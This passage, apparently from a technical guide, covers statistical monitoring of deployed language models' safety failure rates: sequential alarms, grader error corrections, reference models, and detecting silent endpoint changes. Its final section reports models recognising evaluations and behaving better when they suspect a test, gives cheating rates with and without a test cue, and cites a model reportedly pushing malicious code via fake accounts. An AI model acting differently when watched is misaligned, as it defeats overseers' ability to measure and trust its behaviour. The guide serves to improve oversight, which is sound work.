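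**Batch effects.** If both versions run at the same time and conditions shift them equally, the bets are still fair when the model hasn't changed. This guarantee fails if the shift affects only one version, for example because the baseline runs on the tester's own computers. With a batch effect that has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and bets that win or lose 30% on each differing prompt, the average weekly multiplier is 1.32 instead of 1. This happens even if the batch effect averages zero, because each week it shifts the odds of all 500 bets in the same direction. The null hypothesis that the model is unchanged is true here, but the service did not behave the same that week.

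### Alarms for crossing a fixed limit

Some testers need to know only whether the failure rate has passed a limit, not whether it has changed at all. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for a limit set relative to a baseline. The test computes an upper bound on the baseline rate once, and after each batch it computes a lower bound on the current rate that stays valid however often the tester looks. It raises an alarm when the current rate's lower bound exceeds the baseline's upper bound by more than a tolerance. Each bound gets half of the error allowance, so the test can safely reuse one set of baseline answers.

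The size of the baseline then limits how small a rise the test can detect. With 20 failures in 500 independent answers, the upper bound is about 6.1%, so a rise to 6% will almost never raise an alarm, however long the series runs. With 5,000 baseline answers and the same failure rate, the bound would be about 4.6%.

One experiment tested for a 10-point rise in the error rate when a classifier of handwritten digits was given distorted images. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently raised an alarm, although this is arguably the mildest of the distortions to a human eye.

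When the true rate may drift, their method tests the average rate since monitoring began, which reacts slowly to a change after a long stable period. If the failure rate is 4% for a year and then jumps to 8%, the running average doesn't pass a 5% limit until the 18th week at 8%, and the lower bound passes it even later. GLIDE, which uses the same kind of running average, warns about this slow reaction and suggests averaging only the most recent batches.

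GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* gives a worked example with 50 weekly batches and a limit of 30%. With a constant true rate of 28%, a separate test each week gave false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the monitor gave none. When the simulated rate instead began to climb after week 15, it passed the limit in week 18, but the monitor did not raise an alarm until week 38, when the rate was about 55%. The example allowed a 30% lifetime chance of a false alarm, and at the more usual 5% the alarm would have come later.

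Much of the delay comes from treating a whole batch as one observation. GLIDE's formula assumes only that a batch's failure rate is between 0 and 1, and ignores the number of answers in the batch. At the 5% significance level, the lower bound is at least 4.5/t below the running average after t batches, which is at least 8.7 percentage points after a year of weekly batches. If the limit on the failure rate were 5%, a model that failed 8% of the time from the first week would take about 150 weeks to trigger an alarm.

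Putting each answer into the same formula separately would shorten the delay to about 950 answers, or two weeks, but this assumes the answers are independent, so batch effects could cause false alarms. It is safer to cap weekly rates at 20% and rescale 0–20% to 0–1, which cuts the delay to about 30 weeks. Capping can only lower the average, so it can't create a false alarm.

GLIDE's monitor can also combine a few human grades with many automated ones, following *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). It starts with the failure rate among the hand-graded answers, then raises or lowers it by comparing the automated grader's failure rate on the other answers with its rate on the hand-graded ones. This reduces random error without adding the automated grader's consistent mistakes to the estimate.

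### Tracking many categories

A tester who checks ten categories of harm every week at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm each week if the categories are independent. Ten charts that each give a false alarm once in five years will together give one about every six months.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error allowance by the number of categories. With ten categories, a betting test's threshold rises from $20 to $200. Because wealth grows exponentially after a real change, detection takes much less than ten times as long. For example, if a category has 50 prompts a week and its failure rate rises from 4% to 8%, a test started at the time of the rise takes about 3.7 weeks to reach $20 and 6.5 weeks to reach $200.

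A single test on all 500 prompts would be much slower, because the overall rate would rise only to 4.4%, and even the best bets would need about 29 weeks to reach $20. Similarly, in Li's simulations, a test for each scoring criterion that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but separate tests for each topic did.

Averaging the wealth of the ten tests is never slower than Bonferroni. The average is an e-process, just as splitting a dollar between ten fair games is still a fair bet. It reaches $20 by the time any one test reaches $200, and sooner if several categories worsen together. But the guarantee covers only the claim that something changed. Naming the category with the same confidence still requires the stricter $200 threshold.

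Richter and colleagues' test can examine several behaviours at once if the network takes the scores for all of them as input, but it then applies one tolerance to the whole set. To set a different tolerance for each category, they suggest running separate tests with a Bonferroni correction.

### Baselines that move

Xie proposes treating a deployed language model like an industrial process under statistical control. The operator picks a score linked to safety, estimates its normal behaviour and sets an alarm for lasting departures from it. An alarm could lead the operator to start a human review, switch to a fallback system or suspend a feature. Xie adds that earlier guarantees about the model's reliability may no longer hold after an alarm, and the operator may have to rebuild them.

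This works best if normal behaviour does not change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated groups of AI agents that learn from one another. Control limits fixed at the start repeatedly raised alarms about legitimate learning. Limits recalculated from the most recent 200 steps avoided this but missed an agent that gradually turned hostile over 800 steps. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

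A weekly safety series can have the same problem. If the failure rate rises by 0.1 points a week, it goes from 4% to 9.2% in a year. A chart that compares each week with the average of the previous 12 would show a typical gap of only 0.65 points, which is less than one standard error. A chart with a fixed baseline would detect the rise within a few months, but it would also raise an alarm after every intended update.

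Running both charts covers sudden faults and slow drift. The fixed baseline can come from the last release the developer reviewed and approved, and should change only when someone decides to change it and records why.

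## Telling a changed model from a changed test

An alarm shows that the results have changed, but several things besides the model can change them. The provider may have changed its servers, the grader or test software may behave differently, the prompts may have become outdated, or a new release may recognise the test more often than the last one did. Results alone often can't separate these causes. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every check one day and fail one check the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the servers, though ordinary randomness could also explain the failure.

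Each cause needs a comparison in which everything else stays fixed:

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Model | Tracked model against a frozen reference model, in the same batch |
| Provider's servers | Same model through a second provider, plus a daily check of the endpoint |
| Grader | Same stored answers, graded by the old and new graders |
| Test software | Old and new versions of the software, on the same model and day |
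| Prompts | Old and new prompt sets, on the same model and week |
| Recognition of the test | Same prompts, with and without a sign that they are a test |

Testers can use a change log to decide which comparison to run first. Chishti and colleagues record a model identifier and a timestamp with every run. A safety series also needs a record of the grader's version and instructions, the software version, the prompt set and the provider. Testers should change only one of these at a time, and none of them in the week of a model release. The January 2026 drop in Claude Code's results came from a fault in the software around the model, so testers could probably have traced it with a log of that software's versions.

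### Running a reference model

A reference model is a frozen model that gets the same prompts, in the same batch and with the same grader, as the tracked model. If its failure rate moves, the cause is the test or chance. The tester subtracts its change from the tracked model's change:

$$\text{corrected change} = (T_{\text{now}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (R_{\text{now}} - R_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose the tracked model goes from 20 failures in 500 to 31, a rise of 2.2 percentage points, and the reference model goes from 22 to 30, a rise of 1.6. Subtracting the reference model's rise from the tracked model's gives a corrected change of 0.6 points.

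The correction adds the reference model's random error to the tracked model's. With the same 500 prompts each week, each model's change has a standard error of 0.88 points, so the corrected change has a standard error of 0.88 × √2, or 1.24 points. In this example, the correction reduces a rise of 2.5 standard errors to about half a standard error. The minimum detectable change increases from 2.5 points to 3.5, which cancels the whole benefit of reusing the prompts.

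Averaging over more weeks recovers much of the lost precision. If the tester compares this week's results with the average of the previous twelve weeks, for both models, the standard error falls to 0.91 points. Asking the reference model every prompt ten times a week would achieve about the same standard error but require many more queries.

Subtracting the reference model's full change also overcorrects when the test has had no lasting change. Suppose a batch effect of 0.5 points shifts both models equally. The uncorrected weekly change has a standard error of 1.13 points, and full correction increases it. Subtracting 39% of the reference model's change, the fraction that minimises the variance, lowers it to 1.03 points. Full correction reduces the standard error only if the batch effect exceeds about 0.62 points. It seems best to use the reference model mainly as a diagnostic, and to subtract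 its full change when the log shows a lasting change to the test.

The reference model should run on the tester's own computers, because a model behind someone else's API may not be frozen. A locally run model can't reveal faults on the provider's servers, which is why the table lists a second provider. The reference model should also fail about as often as the tracked model, because a model that never fails gives no unsafe answers for a lenient grader to miss.

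### How grader error enters the failure rate

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the link between measured and true accuracy. For a failure rate it becomes

$$\text{measured} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true})$$

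The grader in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, so it measured a true failure rate of 4% as 4.16%. If an update to the grader lowers its specificity to 98%, the measured rate rises to 5.12%, as it would if the model's true failure rate had risen to 5.2% under the old grader. A one-point drop in sensitivity would lower the measured rate by only 0.04 points, because there are 24 safe answers for every unsafe one.

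The problem grows as models get safer. At a true failure rate of 0.5%, the original grader would flag about 1.4% of answers, and 71% of those would be safe.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{measured} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

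The tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also graded, and this adds error. If p is the measured rate, θ the corrected rate, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of hand-graded unsafe and safe answers, Lee and colleagues' variance is

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1)^2}$$

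With 100 hand-graded safe answers and 100 unsafe ones, the weekly standard error rises from 0.89 points to 1.67. Nearly all the error from hand-grading comes from estimating the specificity, since 100 safe answers contain only about one false flag. Lee and colleagues suggest grading a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining labels between safe and unsafe answers according to the errors found. Here that means grading about six safe answers for every unsafe one, which lowers the standard error to 1.51 points with the same 200 labels.

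A series that uses the same grader throughout doesn't need this correction to detect changes, because a constant grader error only rescales them. The correction matters for reporting the level, or for joining two parts of a series scored by different graders.

### A few human labels in every batch

Hand-grading some of each new batch protects against a grader that changes without notice. The labels go further if the tester uses the automated grades to decide where to spend them:

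1. Hand-grade every answer the grader flagged, about 21 a week.
2. Hand-grade a random 100 of the 479 or so that it passed.
3. Multiply the unsafe answers found in step 2 by 4.79, and add the ones confirmed in step 1.

With 16 confirmed failures and one miss, the estimate is 20.8 failures, or 4.2%. The standard error is about 1.17 points for 121 labels, compared with 1.78 for hand-grading 121 answers chosen at random. The estimate is unbiased however badly the grader does that week, provided the human grades are right. Its weakness is that each miss found adds almost a full percentage point to the estimated failure rate. If the grader hasn't changed, the tester can pool the misses from several weeks.

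The first step also checks the grader by itself. The example grader wrongly flags about five safe answers per batch. If its specificity drops to 98%, it will wrongly flag about ten, and only 2.5% of normal batches would have ten or more by chance. When UK AISI tested models for cheating, it checked for the opposite error. It ran its automated monitor on examples of cheating that staff had found by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed, and it described its results as lower bounds. It had also revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives. In a running series, each such revision would need the comparison described below.

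Labels collected for an old model may not correct a judge's errors on a new one. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had automated judges mark answers to exam questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He measured each judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. In one subject, correcting both models' scores with one set of labels gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In his simulations, the shared correction was worse than no correction when a judge's quality differed enough between models.

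Fiedler's result also limits what the reference model can correct. Suppose a stricter grader flags an extra 2% of the tracked model's safe answers because they contain some background detail, but only an extra 0.5% of the reference model's short refusals. The corrected change would still include a false rise of about 1.4 points. The tester therefore also has to check the grader on the tracked model's answers.

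### Replacing the grader

When a tester replaces the grader, the new one should grade the stored answers from earlier batches. Suppose the new grader flags 30 of last week's 500 answers and the old one flagged 20, with 18 flagged by both. The gap is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.74 points, because only the 14 answers on which the graders disagree contribute to the gap. Regrading 13 weeks of answers would reduce the standard error to about 0.21 points if the disagreements are independent. The gap can be large, as it was between the two judges in Larsen's experiment.

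Regrading the old model's answers measures the gap between the two graders only for that model. Running both graders on every new batch for a few months, ideally through at least one model release, shows whether the gap stays the same when the model changes. If it doesn't, no single adjustment can make scores from before and after the grader change comparable.

The old grader may be a model behind an API, and its provider can change or withdraw it. Regrading a fixed set of stored answers every week is an inexpensive way to detect a change. Most of these answers should be borderline, because only a large change in the grader would make it flag a plain refusal.

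### Watching the served model directly

Testers can look for changes in the served model without measuring its safety. Chauvin and colleagues did this hourly for 189 endpoints from 10 providers. For the most likely first tokens, they averaged each token's log probability over 24 requests, compared it with the average over the next 24, and took the mean absolute difference across tokens. They reported a change only if this difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

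Of the 37 suspected changes that passed this strict rule, 34 were on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The makeup of the sample doesn't fully explain that imbalance, because the rate of changes also differed between providers. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three suspected changes in 11.3 years of combined observation, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about 1.1. A tester who rents an open-weight reference model from a host like those seven can expect about one unannounced change a year.

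The researchers couldn't confirm the changes. When they asked four providers about earlier changes, two didn't reply and the other two wouldn't share details, although one of them said it makes changes regularly.

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, published a test in February 2026 that needs only the model's text. It uses prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that a model at temperature zero sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. The procedure is simple:

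1. Send many very short prompts three times each, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of those 50 times to record its usual mix of answers.
3. Send each three times at every later check, and compare the mixes.

Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, which is more than the $0.14 for the log-probability method but about a thirtieth of the cost of the next-best text-only method. The researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of these, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

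### Why a changed endpoint may be just as safe

These tests detect changes that may not affect the model's refusals. One of the 37 changes left the probabilities the same and altered only the text of the tokens, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text. Chauvin and colleagues say their method can't tell a new model from new infrastructure, and they suggest using its alerts to trigger fuller tests.

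In a safety series, the natural response to an alert is to run an extra batch on the same 500 prompts. An unchanged failure rate rules out only large changes, because two such batches can establish stability only to within about 2.6 percentage points. The alert is still useful because it gives the tester a date. If the failure rate later turns out to be higher, the tester can compare all the batches before that date with all those after it, instead of searching the series for the week with the largest apparent change.

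The absence of an alert is also weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because a provider could shorten its answers at busy times without affecting the first token, or recognise the monitoring requests and answer them consistently.

### Three faults under unchanged names

According to Anthropic's postmortem, three faults degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 while the model names stayed the same. One was the routing error described earlier. Another was a bad configuration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. It affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for four days and Sonnet 4 for nine. The third was a compiler bug that could drop the most likely next token. Anthropic confirmed this bug on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models.

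The faults varied widely between platforms. At the peak, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, but on Amazon Bedrock, which also sells access to Claude, the figure never exceeded 0.18%. A tester who sent the same batch through both platforms would have been comparing the same weights on different servers, so a gap between the results would have suggested a server problem.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company says it also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect users' complaints to recent changes. When complaints spiked on August 29, its engineers didn't immediately link them to a routine load-balancing change made that day. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

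Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the faults made answers less safe. Their effect on the failure rate is hard to guess, because garbled instructions for something harmful may be useless, and a grader could mark them safe. A falling failure rate can therefore be a sign of a fault.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

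Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts when it recognises the test and 6% when it doesn't. If it recognises 40% of them, the measured rate is

$$0.4 \times 1\% + 0.6 \times 6\% = 4\%$$

If the next release recognises 80% and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 2%. The series shows failures halving, but a user whose requests don't look like a test would see no improvement. A reference model doesn't help, because its own recognition hasn't changed. Subtracting its change would credit the whole fall to the new release. (For a single frozen model on a fixed set of prompts, recognition stays about the same and cancels in comparisons between weeks.)

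A flat series can also mislead. Suppose recognition rises from 40% to 80% while the measured failure rate stays at 4%. If the failure rate on recognised prompts stays at 1%, the rate on unrecognised prompts must have risen from 6% to 16%. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of recognising them. The post treats the similar scores as a sign of losing ground, partly because of this increased recognition.

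That reading assumes that recognising a test makes models behave better. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing this recognition increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. But *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* found that the effect on safety differed between models, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the opposite result, in which models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. So the direction of the bias has to be measured for each model.

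One way to measure it is to run the batch twice, with and without a sentence saying that it is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this in a single environment that tempts models to cheat, and calls the results very tentative:

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

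The newer model improved by 23 points without the sentence and by 46 points with it. A series whose prompts mentioned its purpose would have shown twice the progress. Even 34% may be too low an estimate for real use, since the model may have recognised some of the unlabelled runs as tests.

The same design has little power at a 4% failure rate. With 500 prompts, the standard error is 0.88 points for the effect of the sentence and 1.24 points for the difference in that effect between two releases. An environment where models fail often, like peralice's, is a better place to measure it.

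How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognizes a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who counted only those mentions would have concluded that recognition was falling.

Anthropic also uses internal readings from the model to count the test transcripts in which recognition of the test is linked to a specific choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) lists the shares as 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far recognition changed the behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, the 43% can't be used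 to adjust a failure rate. It also can't be compared with UK AISI's 96%, which counts cases where the model only considered the possibility that it was being tested.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their tests, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test.

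More realistic prompts would reduce the problem, but they have to keep improving. OpenAI notes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. It also found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained somewhat useful for ranking models. A tester who makes the environments more realistic should run the old and new versions side by side on each release, as with any new prompt set. The gap between their results may change from one release to the next, because a newer model may more easily recognize the old version as a test.
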